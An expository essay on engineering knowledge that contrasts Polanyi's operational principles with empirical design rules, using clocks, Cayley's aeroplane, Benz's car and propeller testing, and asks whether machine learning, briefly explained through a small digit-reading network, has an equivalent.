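# Operational Principles and Empirical Design Rules in Engineering, and Whether Machine Learning Has an Equivalent

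## What engineers know, and how a neural network is made

Engineers have several kinds of knowledge about the devices they build, and a person can have one kind without the others. One person can explain why an aircraft flies. The engine turns the propeller, which drives the aircraft forward, the wings push the oncoming air downward, and the air pushes back on the wings, holding up the weight. Another person has a table of test results showing which propeller to fit for a given engine and flying speed. The second person can use the table to choose a good propeller without knowing why its blades do better than the rest, whereas the first person's explanation is too general for making that choice.

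The explanation is an operational principle, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for an account of how a device's parts, each doing its own job, together achieve the device's purpose. The table is an empirical design rule, which is guidance on what to build that is based on trial or measurement and does not require an account of why it works. Engineers have long had both kinds of knowledge. In machine learning, which is newer, practitioners plainly know how to make systems that perform well, but it is much less clear whether they know how those systems work in the way people know how an aircraft works.

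### Walter Vincenti and the case against "applied science"

Walter Vincenti (1917–2019), an American aerodynamicist who became a historian, gave the distinction most of its present form. In June 1940 he joined the Ames Aeronautical Laboratory in California, part of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government body that became NASA. He recalled in a 1997 interview, Invention & Technology's *What Engineers Know*, that the laboratory was then little more than a construction shack and two holes for foundations. Vincenti helped to design NACA's first sizeable supersonic wind tunnel and then ran it with a staff of about 45. According to Stanford News' *Walter G. Vincenti, engineer who helped make supersonic flight possible* (2019), his findings led manufacturers to adopt the swept wing. He became a professor at Stanford in 1957 and helped to found the university's programme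 on technology and society in 1971.

Vincenti worked on the theory of transonic flow after a test aircraft had already broken the sound barrier. In transonic flow, part of the air around an aircraft moves faster than sound and part moves slower. He told Invention & Technology that theory typically followed practice in this way, and that cases of a well-developed theory coming first were hard to find.

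Vincenti began studying engineering knowledge partly because of a lunch in the early 1970s, when the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked him, "What is it you engineers really do?" Rosenberg was also puzzled by references to the Britannia Bridge, a railway bridge built in Wales in the 1840s, that kept turning up in writings on cranes and ships, and he asked Vincenti what those fields had taken from it. The bridge consisted of two enormous box beams of wrought-iron plate, and the trains ran inside them. Its engineers found by testing that the main danger was buckling in the thin plates along the top, a problem nobody had studied. Vincenti concluded that the other fields were drawing on what these tests had taught about thin-walled structures. Engineers built only a few more bridges of this type, but the knowledge was useful for crane beams, ships' hulls and eventually metal aircraft. Rosenberg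 and Vincenti published the story as a book in 1978.

Vincenti's larger work, *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, followed in 1990. Its five case studies, four of them first published as journal articles from 1979 onward, come from American aeronautics between 1908 and 1953. They cover the choice of wing sections, the qualities that make an aircraft satisfactory to fly, a method for analysing flows, propeller testing, and flush riveting, which sets rivet heads level with an aircraft's skin to reduce drag.

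Vincenti argued in the book that technology is "an autonomous body of knowledge" that interacts with science and often draws on it. He was opposing the belief that engineering is applied science, with scientists producing the knowledge and engineers deducing practical results from it. If that were so, anyone who understood scientific knowledge would have nothing more to learn about engineering knowledge. In the opening pages, which the blog post *Engineering Knowledge* (2014) reproduces, he cited a British engineer who told the Royal Aeronautical Society in 1922 that "Aeroplanes are not designed by science, but by art". He also noted that Stanford's engineering school needed its own library because engineers used books and journals that the physics and chemistry libraries did not keep.

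A separate library proves little by itself, so the argument rests mainly on the case studies. In these, engineers produce knowledge that no scientist had supplied, sometimes because no scientist had any use for it. In the memorial *Walter G. Vincenti*, Vincenti's Stanford colleague Corn (2026) traces his conviction that engineers create knowledge to his years at the wind tunnel, where he had produced such knowledge himself. Corn's list of Vincenti's publications includes the original article on riveting, whose title begins "Technological Knowledge without Science".

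### Six categories of design knowledge

After arguing that engineers have knowledge of their own, Vincenti divides what designers know into six categories in his seventh chapter. Schmidt (2008) briefly defines each category in *What Structural Engineers Know*, and the definitions below mostly follow his.

*Fundamental design concepts* are a device's operational principle and its normal configuration, which is the general shape and arrangement that practitioners agree best embodies the principle. For an aeroplane, the principle is the account of propeller, wings and lift above. A familiar configuration puts the wings towards the front and the tail at the back. Other arrangements can fly, but a designer who starts from this one does not have to decide where the wings and tail go.

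*Criteria and specifications* turn a general aim into a number that a designer can work to. Pilots want a fighter that manoeuvres easily, but that doesn't tell a designer how big to make the tail. Engineers settled on "stick force per g", the pull a pilot must exert on the control stick for each additional g of acceleration. According to Ian Alexander in Scenario Plus' *Book Review*, this took 25 years of research and development. Before then, a Captain Hatcher complained in a memo that the military would specify that "the airplane shall be perfect in all respects" and leave the contractor to guess.

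*Theoretical tools* are the formulas, theories and concepts that engineers calculate and reason with. One of Vincenti's case studies concerns control-volume analysis. An engineer draws an imaginary closed surface around a jet engine, for example, and adds up the mass, momentum and energy that cross it. The engineer can then calculate the thrust without working out the flow inside. Physics textbooks of the period left the method out. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025) lists the kinds of theoretical tools in Vincenti's text, which range from pure mathematics to assumptions that engineers know may be wrong but use because they are convenient.

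*Quantitative data* include measured facts, such as the strength of an aluminium alloy, and prescribed figures, such as the safety factor by which a designer multiplies the largest expected load. *Practical considerations* are things people learn mostly on the job and often know without realising it. A designer who has watched riveters at work, for instance, leaves room for their tools. *Design instrumentalities* are the procedures, habits of thought and skills of judgement that designers use to develop a design. One such procedure is to split the design of an aircraft into wing, tail and landing gear, and then check that the separate solutions fit together.

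Vincenti acknowledged that the categories in his list overlap and may be incomplete. Stacey and colleagues note that he also acknowledged that his background in aeronautics and his focus on design had biased the account.

The contrast between operational principles and empirical design rules is simpler than these six categories. Operational principles belong to one of them, fundamental design concepts. "Empirical design rule" is not Vincenti's term, and it covers material from several of his categories. A propeller table is quantitative data, and the habit of leaving room for the riveter is a practical consideration. A formula that engineers trust mainly because it has worked before is a theoretical tool on Schmidt's definition, and the right stick force for a fighter is a specification that came from flight tests and pilots' opinions. Some of what Vincenti listed is neither an operational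 principle nor an empirical design rule. Control-volume analysis, for example, rests on general laws of physics and does not describe any particular device. But the simpler contrast provides a single test for any piece of design guidance, which is whether it depends on knowing how the device works.

The two kinds of knowledge are usually mixed together, in aeronautics and in other fields. De Vries's *The Nature of Technological Knowledge* (2003) applies Vincenti's categories to a case from microchip manufacture. In 1967 Else Kooi, a chemist at the Philips laboratory in the Netherlands, heated a piece of silicon coated with silicon nitride, hoping that an oxide layer would grow beneath the coating. Oxide grew only on the uncoated back. Kooi saw at once that if he coated some areas and left others bare, heating would grow oxide only in the bare areas, and the oxide would insulate the regions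 on either side of it from each other. That reasoning explains what each layer does. But he then had to remove the nitride, and the one acid that removed it also removed the oxide. He solved this with lead oxide, which he had used in an earlier experiment to make oxidation happen at lower temperatures. It turned the coating into a lead glass that dissolved in acid too dilute to remove the oxide. Someone could follow that step as a recipe and get a working chip without understanding the chemistry.

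### What people write and what training sets

Kooi chose the layers himself and knew what he wanted each one to do. Machine learning works differently. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) compares it with the conventional engineering process, which relies on domain knowledge and a design made for the specific problem. In machine learning, people specify an objective, a model to train and an optimization technique, and training then produces the solution from large amounts of data.

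The model is very often a neural network, which is a long calculation built out of many small ones. Each small calculation, or unit, takes in some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with one further adjustable number b, and applies a simple fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the connections between units. People fix it before training starts. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and people usually count the b's among them.

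A small network for reading handwritten digits takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels as input, which gives 784 brightness values. The designer might use one middle layer of 100 units and a final layer of ten, one for each digit, and convert the ten final outputs into probabilities. The middle layer then has 784 × 100 weights and 100 b's, and the final layer has 100 × 10 weights and 10 b's, for a total of 79,510 adjustable numbers. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions.

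The weights start out random, and the network's answers are useless. To improve them, the designer needs a measure of error, called the loss. For the digit reader, a standard choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct digit. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss is largest when the network is confident in a wrong answer.

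Training then lowers the loss by gradient descent. For a batch of example images, a computer works out the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. It moves each weight a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If a weight is 0.40, its slope is 2, and the learning rate is 0.01, the new value is 0.38. The computer does this for all 79,510 numbers at once, takes another batch, and repeats the step many thousands of times. A language model is trained in essentially the same way, except that its task is to predict the next fragment of a text.

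The training recipe consists of the data, the objective, the optimizer (the particular version of gradient descent) and settings such as the learning rate. People write the recipe and the architecture, but not the weights. Running the same recipe again from a different random start produces different weights, although the new network may read digits about as well as the old one. An aircraft company can usually find the engineer who decided how thick a certain plate should be and ask for the reason, but nobody chose the value of any of the 79,510 numbers in the digit reader.

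Anyone who has the trained network, meaning its architecture and its particular weights, can read every weight and follow every multiplication for a given image. But they cannot tell from these numbers what function any part has, meaning what it contributes to the whole network. Interpretability research tries to find this out after training. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Its researchers use the word "circuit" for a set of connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation.

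One of their basic methods is ablation, which means removing or disabling a part to see what changes. Suppose a researcher sets five units of the digit reader to zero, and the network then confuses 4s with 9s but reads the other digits as well as before. The five units probably help to tell 4s from 9s. But the inference could be wrong, because a part can be necessary for a job without doing it. A radio goes silent without its fuse, for example, even though the fuse does not help select a station.

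## What an operational principle is

Michael Polanyi set out the idea of an operational principle in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He describes a machine as a set of parts, "each of which has a function of its own" within one rational operation (p. 331). The operational principle is the chain of reasons for having each part and for joining the parts so that they serve a purpose together. Polanyi had been a physical chemist in Berlin and Manchester and had first-hand experience of industrial invention. Beira's *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, which collects the discussion of machines in *Personal Knowledge*, notes that he co-owned several patents and contributed to the one for the krypton lamp.

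On page 176, Polanyi widened the term "operational principle" to include "constructional principles", which tell people how to build machines or houses. Builders can follow these without knowing the reasons for them, so the wider sense covers some empirical design rules. From here on, the term has only the narrower meaning given on page 331.

### How a pendulum clock works

A pendulum clock gives a short and complete example. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, a paper on what software developers could learn from older branches of engineering, explains the clock roughly as follows:

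1. Gravity pulls on a weight, and the weight turns a barrel.
2. A train of gears carries the turning force from the barrel to the hands and to a toothed escapement wheel.
3. The escapement wheel advances by one tooth for each swing of the pendulum.
4. The hands therefore turn by an amount proportional to the number of swings.
5. The pendulum swings at an almost constant rate, so the position of the hands shows how much time has passed since someone set them.

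The weight powers the clock and the pendulum sets its rate. The escapement lets the pendulum control how fast the weight can fall. Jackson doesn't mention that the escapement also gives the pendulum a small push at each swing. Without the push, friction would soon bring the pendulum to rest, which is why a clock stops when its weight reaches the bottom.

Anyone who follows the explanation can also work out where the clock will fail. Jackson points out that it cannot work where gravity is absent or too weak, or on a ship, where the pendulum's support tilts and accelerates. Nor can it work under oil or water, because the liquid resists the pendulum and partly holds up the weight. For small swings, the time T that a simple pendulum takes to go out and back depends on its length L and on the acceleration due to gravity g:

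T = 2π√(L/g)

A pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing back and forth. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, it would take about five. Heat also slows a pendulum, because a metal rod lengthens as it warms. With a plain steel rod, a rise of ten degrees Celsius makes the clock lose about five seconds a day. Early pendulum clocks ran fast in winter and slow in summer, but customers needed them all year. Jackson explains that the solution was a temperature-compensated pendulum, which keeps its centre of gravity at a constant distance from its pivot.

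### Inventions, discoveries and patents

An operational principle concerns a way of getting something that people want. Polanyi wrote on page 328 that it "differs altogether from an observational statement", such as the pendulum formula, which was true before anyone built a clock and applies equally to a lamp swinging on a chain. Gulick, in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, quotes his remark on page 331 that such an action "can succeed or fail". A clock that loses ten minutes a day has failed, but a lamp swinging at the same rate as the clock's pendulum has not failed at anything. In a revised version of a lecture he gave at Yale in 1962, Polanyi added that people who try out a machine are testing whether it is practicable. They are not testing the laws of nature, except in the sense that everyone relies on those laws at every moment.

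Polanyi used patent law as evidence that society already recognises the difference. On pages 176 and 177 he explains that a patent makes an invention public and gives the inventor a monopoly on using it. These aims conflict for a newly discovered fact, because nobody can have a monopoly on a fact that everyone knows, but they are compatible for an operational principle, because a court can stop unauthorised people from using a method that anyone is free to read about. The courts also ask whether an invention is far enough from what came before, and Polanyi took the width of that gap as a measure of ingenuity. An invention must also bring a material advantage, a point he had already made in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), where he contrasted invention with pure science, whose validity does not change with supply and demand.

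Patents also show how general operational principles are. In *Polanyi's 'Ontological Equation'*, Hammond, writing as an engineer, takes up Polanyi's observation that patents use the widest possible terms to cover as many embodiments of a principle as they can. A clockmaker can use brass or wood, and a long or short pendulum, without departing from the five steps above.

Patent law separates facts from methods, as Polanyi held, but a patent doesn't prove that its owner has an operational principle as he defines it on page 331. An inventor can patent a process that works for reasons nobody understands, as long as the patent describes it well enough for a skilled reader to carry it out.

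### Polanyi's argument about physics

Polanyi went on to a stronger claim. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), in a passage that Jackson quotes, he maintained that a "complete physical and chemical topography" of an object, in effect a map of all its matter, would not tell us whether the object is a machine. If it is one, the map would not tell us how it works or what it is for. Put together from his various writings, the argument has four premises:

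1. To know that an object is a machine, and how it works, a person must know its purpose and what its parts contribute to that purpose.
2. Physics and chemistry have no concepts of purpose, function or success.
3. The laws of physics and chemistry do not fix a machine's structure, since they hold equally in a working machine and in a wrecked one.
4. What physics and chemistry can do is establish the conditions under which a machine will succeed, and account for its failures.

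Polanyi concluded that nobody can derive an operational principle from physics and chemistry, and that studying a machine physically is useful only to someone who already knows its principle. In *On the Modern Mind* (1965), he applied the same reasoning to living things, whose mechanisms he thought were based on physical laws but could not be explained by them.

The premise about purpose is close to a definition, and someone could reject it. A physicist who can predict every movement in a clock surely knows, in one sense, how it works. But the predictions would cover the ticking, the slight warming of the gears and the turning of the hands alike, and nothing in them would show that turning the hands is the clock's purpose. Polanyi wrote on page 359 that a complete physical specification would "dissolve altogether" our knowledge of a machine. *Do Life Processes Transcend Physics and Chemistry?*,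 by Holton, Polanyi and colleagues, reproduces a 1967 panel discussion between Polanyi, the biophysicist John Platt and others. Platt said that a person could understand all the physics of a neon tube, down to the electrons and ions, without realising that the tube spells out "Joe's Bar and Grill".

Physics has no concept of purpose, but less follows from this than Polanyi thought. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, another member of the panel, argued that a new term at a higher level does not rule out an explanation from a lower one. Scientists can sometimes state, in lower-level terms, a condition that is sufficient for the higher-level property, and Nagel's examples of successful reduction included the laws of heat. For the clock, "keeps good time" could mean that the angle of the hour hand stays within some small margin of 30 degrees for each hour that has passed, which is a purely physical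 condition. People single out that condition from all the others the clock satisfies because they want to know the time, and physics does not supply that reason.

Polanyi's main claim was that the laws of physics do not determine a machine's structure. In *Life's Irreducible Structure*, Polanyi (1968) called that structure "boundary conditions", a term borrowed from physics. By shaping and joining the parts, engineers restrict what natural forces can do and put those forces to use. When the machine breaks, the forces still act, but without that restriction. Colin Duriez, in a response printed with the paper in 1970, gave the example of a car crushed into a cube at a junkyard, which obeys the laws of physics exactly as it did on the road.

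At the panel Polanyi supported this claim with mathematics. Many laws of nature are differential equations, and solving one introduces constants that the equation itself does not determine. The law for a falling ball, for instance, fixes only its acceleration. Its height after a time t is

h = h₀ + v₀t − ½gt²

and the starting height h₀ and starting speed v₀ have to come from somewhere else. Nagel agreed, and replied that this is so for every physical system. An astronomer who explains a planet's orbit also has to supply a starting position and speed. If an explanation had to derive such things from the laws, nobody could ever explain anything, so Nagel called Polanyi's requirements for explanation "excessive". Polanyi then said that he did not deny that irreducible systems of this kind exist in inanimate nature, and he mentioned the atmosphere.

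Nagel's argument was the stronger one. The opposing argument also has a simpler problem: a complete physical description of a clock already includes the shape and position of every gear. The laws of physics do not determine those shapes, so there is good reason to think that nobody could deduce the existence of clocks from physics. But this gives us no reason to think that someone with a full description of a particular clock could not work out how it operates.

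Physics can explain a machine's successes as well as its breakdowns, so the last premise, about failure, overstates the difference between them. Polanyi wrote as if physics explained the breakdowns and only described the conditions that make success possible. But the pendulum formula explains why the clock runs slow in summer and, with a different value of L, why it keeps time in spring. Physics just doesn't give a reason for calling one result a success and the other a fault.

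Much of the argument depends on purpose, and the obvious reply is that someone could supply it. Suppose an investigator who has never seen a clock is given a complete physical description of one and told that people use it to tell the time. The investigator could simulate the clock on a computer, remove one part at a time, and check whether the hands still keep time. Removing the pendulum would make the hands race, while removing the decorative case would change little. The investigator could use these results to assign functions to the parts, and might well arrive at something like Jackson's five steps.

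An investigator might not even need to be told a machine's purpose. An hour hand that goes round exactly twice a day strongly suggests the purpose of a clock to anyone who knows that people divide up the day. Polanyi himself wrote in 1968 that a machine's topography is "meaningless until we guess how the device works", and an investigator can check a guess against the topography.

Polanyi's original statement still holds after this reply, because the investigator needed something beyond physics, either the purpose or some knowledge of the people who might have had it. But the reply refutes the suggestion that a physical description is useless to someone who does not yet know the operational principle. A person who has every weight of the digit-reading network is in much the same position as the investigator. They have a complete description and know the purpose, but still have to find the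 parts and their functions.

### How George Cayley separated lift from propulsion

Sir George Cayley, an English baronet, published the operational principle of the aeroplane more than ninety years before anyone flew one under power. Cayley, in *On Aerial Navigation*, a series that began in Nicholson's Journal in November 1809, reduced the whole problem to making "a surface support a given weight" by applying power to the resistance of the air. He began with large birds that glide with their wings held still. Air pushes on a tilted wing roughly at right angles to its surface, and Cayley split this push into an upward part, which holds up the bird's weight, and a backward part, which slows it down. If R is the push and θ the angle between the wing and its path, then

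support = R cos θ

retarding force = R sin θ

Cayley imagined 200 square feet of thin cloth carrying a man and a machine that together weighed 200 pounds. He set the angle at six degrees and the speed at 35 feet per second, or about 24 miles an hour. From other people's experiments, his own measurements and the flight of rooks, he estimated that each square foot would receive a push of one pound. So R is 200 pounds, the support is about 199 pounds, and the retarding force is about 21 pounds. If a cord held the sail like a kite in a wind of that speed, the pull on the cord would be about 21 pounds.

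The next two steps turn the kite into an aeroplane. Cayley observed that it makes no difference whether the wind blows against the surface or something drives the surface through still air at the same speed. A person pulling the cord forward would therefore keep the machine up, and so would any other source of power that pulled equally hard in place of the cord. The surface now only provides support, and some other part overcomes the 21 pounds of resistance, so a designer can change the means of propulsion without changing the wing. Cayley expected to drive the machine with moving surfaces of some sort but had not settled on a propeller, and he discussed wing-like strokes at length in the instalment of March 1810.

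In February 1810, Cayley assigned functions to more parts of the machine. Setting the two sides of the wing at a shallow upward angle, like a very wide V, stops the machine from rolling. Placing the centre of gravity below the wing helps to keep it level from front to back. A tail that moves up and down makes it climb or descend, and a vertical sail on the tail steers it. Cayley tested all of this on a glider with a surface of 300 square feet. When someone ran with it into a gentle breeze, it often lifted the runner and carried him several yards. It broke by accident before Cayley could test any means of propulsion.

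Some failures follow directly from the account. Cayley held that the push of the air grows with the square of the speed, so at half the speed and the same angle, the sail would hold up only a quarter of the load. His figures also show that a correct principle does not guarantee a workable machine. Pulling 21 pounds at 35 feet per second takes 735 foot-pounds of work per second, or about one and a third horsepower. Cayley estimated that a light one-horsepower steam engine, with coal and water for an hour, would weigh about 160 pounds. An engine strong enough for the job would have weighed more than 200 pounds, leaving no lift for the man. Cayley believed that birds flew at a much smaller angle than six degrees, which would reduce the pull, but powered aeroplanes still did not become practical until the petrol engine was available. He also had no settled theory of how air pushes on a curved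 wing, and he admitted that the one he offered might be wrong.

A bird uses the same wings for both support and propulsion. According to Cayley, the part of the wing nearest the body mostly gives support, while the outer third twists as it beats and drives the bird forward. He saw several reasons why this would be hard to copy on a large scale. Large wings take longer over each stroke, so the machine would sink further during the return stroke than the next beat could recover. The air's push on a long wing also acts on the engine through a long lever.

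A helicopter's lifting surfaces rotate, which holds the machine up even when it is not moving forward. Cayley built a toy of this kind in 1796 from two corks, each with four slanted feathers. A whalebone bow and a string spun the corks in opposite directions, and the toy rose to the ceiling. He thought the same arrangement with large planes and an engine might be best for simply going up, but he wanted speed, which he believed needed a different structure.

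All three devices hold a weight in the air, yet knowing how one works does not tell a designer how to build another. They also fail differently. When an aeroplane's engine stops, its wing keeps supporting it as long as it glides forward, whereas a helicopter stays up only while its rotor turns. Cayley's machine glided in this way from a hilltop.

### What Vincenti added

Cayley's principle leaves many choices open, such as whether to have one pair of wings or two, and whether to put the tail at the front or the back. Walter Vincenti therefore paired the operational principle with the normal configuration, which practitioners usually arrive at by trial and error. The historian Eugene Ferguson explains in *The Mind's Eye: Nonverbal Thought in Technology* (1977) that there may be only one acceptable arrangement of a motorcycle's parts, but that it is neither obvious nor predictable by science.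 The early designers had to decide on other grounds where to put the engine, battery, fuel tank and spark coil, and their mistakes became clear over time.

Vincenti then distinguished two kinds of design. In normal design, the engineer knows from the start how the device works and what features it usually has, and expects a device designed that way to do its job. Jackson quotes Vincenti's example of an aircraft engine from the years before the jet. Its designer took for granted that it would have pistons, burn petrol and run on a four-stroke cycle. The cylinders would be arranged in a circle if they were air-cooled and in straight rows if they were liquid-cooled. The type of valve was also settled. The designer still had to make the engine lighter, more powerful or more fuel-efficient, which could be very difficult.

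In radical design, the designer largely doesn't know how to arrange the device "or even how it works". The designer has never seen one and hopes only to make something that works well enough to be worth developing. Jackson's example is Karl Benz's first car, which Benz patented in 1886. It had three wheels with solid rubber tyres, and a single-cylinder engine behind the seat that the driver started by turning a large flywheel by hand. Belts and chains carried the power to the back wheels. Jackson (2008), in *Problems, Solutions and Requirements*, adds that it had no gearbox or front springs.

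The car's worst fault was its steering. The single front wheel made the car unstable on anything but a smooth surface, and the crank for turning it was too short to give the driver much control. Benz probably chose one front wheel because he could not see how to steer two. On a bend, the inner wheel follows a tighter circle than the outer one, so it has to turn more sharply. If a car's front wheels are 1.5 metres apart, its axles are 2.5 metres apart, and the middle of its back axle follows a circle of 5 metres' radius, the inner front wheel has to point about 30.5 degrees away from straight ahead and the outer one about 23.5 degrees. A carriage builder had patented a linkage that turns the wheels by different angles some seventy years earlier, but Benz did not know of it. He worked out the solution himself, patented his version in 1891, and used it on a four-wheeled car in 1893.

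Benz's design was radical more in how its parts were arranged than in how they worked. He had already built successful petrol engines, and carriages were familiar to him. Jackson accepts that no design is radical in every respect, since designers always bring something from earlier work, so Vincenti's normal and radical design are better understood as the ends of a scale. Car design became normal slowly. There was an international industry by about 1905, but Jackson dates normal design in cars only to the 1920s, and the standard car kept gaining features such as independent front suspension and disc brakes for decades afterwards.

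A normal configuration also gives engineers a common type of design to which their findings apply. The results of the research behind "stick force per g", for example, applied to symmetrical aircraft with a straight wing and a tail at the back. A designer who departed from that arrangement could not rely on those results.

Jackson found the opposite situation in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults caused massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In the published investigation, the mechanical parts had standard names, such as the turntable and the flattener, but the software parts had none, so the investigators had to use names from the program code. Their recommendations mostly covered general good practice, such as documentation and testing. Jackson thought they could not recommend anything specific about the software's design because there was no standard design to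 refer to.

### A four-part test

Neither Polanyi nor Vincenti drew up a test for recognising an operational principle. The one that follows is a summary, made here, of what the two of them wrote. A statement is an operational principle if it

1. names the parts of the device,
2. gives each part a function,
3. shows how the functions combine to achieve the purpose, and
4. implies when the device will fail.

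The first three conditions restate page 331 of *Personal Knowledge*. A parts list meets only the first of them. "A pendulum clock keeps time because pendulums swing regularly" is true, but it fails the third because it does not explain how the swinging affects the hands. Vincenti mainly limits what the test requires. A statement can pass without specifying the size or position of every part, because those belong to the configuration or to the detailed design.

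The fourth condition draws on Polanyi's remark that an action of this kind can succeed or fail, and it is the hardest to meet with a plausible story. Once people know what a device does, they can think of a function for almost any part. Someone might suppose that a clock's wooden case steadies its rate. If so, the clock should run less steadily without the case, which anyone can check by removing it.

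The condition allows for machines that keep working when a part breaks, although Hammond attributes to Polanyi something like the view that any broken part stops the machine. An aircraft with two engines can often fly on one, and a good account of the aircraft would lead a reader to expect this. Some statements that meet the condition are better than others. Jackson's account of the clock meets it, but the version that includes the escapement's push on the pendulum is better, because a reader can also work out from it that the clock will stop when the weight reaches the floor.

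## What an empirical design rule is

A clockmaker who can explain how a clock works still has to decide which oil to put on the pivots and how hard to make the steel. Engineers often settle such matters by trial or measurement, and the results are empirical design rules. A rule is empirical if repeated success or measured results would give engineers good reason to follow it even if every explanation of it turned out to be wrong.

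### Tables, formulas, rules of thumb and margins

The simplest empirical rules are tables and charts of measurements. An engineer finds the entry closest to the case at hand and designs from it, as an aircraft company did when it chose the Davis wing because of its wind-tunnel results. It is usually safe to estimate a value between two measured ones, but not one far outside the measured range, because the table doesn't show where the pattern stops.

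A fitted formula condenses the measurements into an equation whose constants come from the data. It is quicker to use than a table but, like a table, is less reliable outside the range of the data. The scaling laws of machine learning are fitted formulas.

A rule of thumb is a simple instruction for getting a particular result that people can follow without advanced knowledge. It may come from experience, trial and error, science, or a mixture of these, but a rule derived from theory and never tried would not count as empirical. *Design Principles* (Fu, Yang and Wood, 2016) gives the example that a bolt should have at least one and a half turns in the threads. An apprentice can learn that in a few seconds. But rules of thumb are hard to adjust to new conditions, and this one doesn't help if the bolt is steel and the nut is soft plastic.

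Safety factors allow for what engineers do not know. Aircraft designers commonly multiply the largest load they expect in service by 1.5, so a fitting expected to carry at most 10,000 pounds must be able to hold 15,000. The margin covers flaws in the metal, mistakes in the calculation and unforeseen loads, without the designer having to find out which of these is present. Engineers keep the figure of 1.5 because structures built with it have mostly held, though nobody can derive it from the way a wing works.

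Engineers also use theories they know to be false. They may treat heat as a substance that flows through a wall, or a vacuum as something that sucks. The suction theory correctly predicts that a pump can empty a well five metres deep. It does not explain why the pump fails at a depth of about ten metres, where the pressure of the outside air can push the water no higher. Engineers can therefore use a false theory safely only within limits, which they have to learn from experience or from a better theory.

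Engineers can also measure how far to trust a theory. Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* describes a study of wings at supersonic speeds that he directed in his wind tunnel between 1946 and 1948. He distinguishes this kind of assessment from scientists' use of theory to understand the physical world. A designer may accept a theory that is always a few per cent out if someone has established how much to allow for.

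Researchers who study design have their own vocabulary for such guidance. After reviewing 66 sources, Fu and colleagues proposed definitions of three terms that people often use interchangeably:

- A *principle* is a fundamental rule or law that people have drawn from extensive experience or empirical evidence, and that makes a successful design more likely. One of their examples is to make an object expand or collapse so that it takes up more or less room.
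- A *guideline* has the same kind of support but depends more on context. Their example is to reduce the use of a resource by optimizing how fast and for how long a product uses it.
- A *heuristic* rests on intuition, tacit knowledge or practical understanding, and leads to a solution that is satisfactory but not necessarily the best. The rule about bolts is a heuristic.

By these definitions, all three are normally empirical design rules, including the one called a principle. An operational principle explains how one kind of device works, whereas "expand or collapse" is advice for inventing something and could apply equally to an umbrella or a folding ladder, which work in different ways. Among the definitions that Fu and colleagues collected, the closest to an operational principle is the "working principle" of the engineers Pahl and Beitz, which combines a physical effect with the shapes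 and materials that use it.

### What people knew about propellers in 1917

William Durand and Everett Lesley's propeller tests at Stanford, one of Vincenti's five case studies, are the best-known example of engineers deliberately producing empirical rules. According to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023), the work ran from 1916 to 1926, began with a $4,000 NACA contract, and covered 125 propellers.

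The tests were not needed to explain how a propeller works. McDaniel's *1903 Wright Propellers* recounts that the Wright brothers ran wind-tunnel experiments in early 1903 and concluded that propellers are rotating wings that produce lift. The engine turns the shaft, the angled blades drive air backwards, the air pushes the blades forwards, and the hub and shaft transmit that thrust to the aircraft. This account identifies the parts, their functions and how they combine. It also implies a way that a propeller can fail. If the aircraft flies too fast for the propeller's rate of rotation, the air meets the blades at so small an angle that they produce no thrust, and at even higher speeds the propeller acts as a brake.

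The same account suggests a way to calculate a propeller's performance. An engineer can divide the blade into slices, treat each slice as a small wing, look up the lift and drag already measured for a wing of that section, and add up the results. But a slice of propeller blade does not behave exactly like a wing in a wind tunnel. The slices adjoin one another, those near the tip move much faster than those near the hub, and they all meet air that the blades have already disturbed. Several years into the programme, *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* compared such calculations, using five slices per blade, with the measured results for 80 model propellers. The calculations needed corrections for the angle of attack, the proportions of the blade, its speed and the interference between its parts. No generally accepted theory supplied these corrections, and working them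 out for any particular propeller involved considerable uncertainty.

So engineers had an operational principle for the propeller but no reliable way to get numbers from it. A designer who wanted to know whether a wide blade would waste more power than a narrow one had to try both.

### Forty-eight wooden models

Durand and Lesley tried them by parameter variation, which means measuring a device's performance repeatedly while changing its dimensions or operating conditions systematically. In the first report, Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, describes 48 models, each three feet in diameter. They differed in five respects:

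- the pitch, which is how far the propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through the air like a screw through wood, at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 of the diameter;
- whether the pitch was the same all along the blade or varied;
- the average width of the blade, at 0.15 or 0.20 of the radius;
- the outline of the blade, nearly straight or curved and tapering;
- the driving face of the blade, flat or hollowed.

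Combining these in every possible way gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 propellers. Testing them all was expensive, but it provided 24 pairs that differed only in, for example, the driving face. If the flat-faced model does better in nearly every pair, the advantage probably comes from the face and not from another feature that happened to accompany it.

Craftsmen shaped the model propellers by hand from sugar pine to fit templates, then varnished them. A fan eleven feet across drew air through the tunnel at about 30 or 40 miles an hour, while a motor turned the model at a series of speeds. The propeller shaft could slide lengthwise, so the experimenters could measure its pull with a balance, to about a hundredth of a pound. To measure the torque, or turning effort, they put a coiled spring in the drive shaft, with a disk on each side of the spring and an electrical contact on each disk. When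 the spring twisted, the two contacts no longer passed their brushes at the same moment. The observer moved one brush around the shaft until a click in a telephone receiver showed that the contacts were passing their brushes together again, and the distance the brush had moved gave the twist.

Steeper pitch generally raised a propeller's maximum efficiency. Narrow blades were mostly more efficient than wide ones, and curved outlines more efficient than straight ones. Propellers with hollowed faces absorbed 11 to 35 per cent more power than those with flat faces but were markedly less efficient. There were exceptions, such as some wide blades with hollowed faces that slightly outperformed the matching narrow ones when the propeller turned fast and moved forward slowly.

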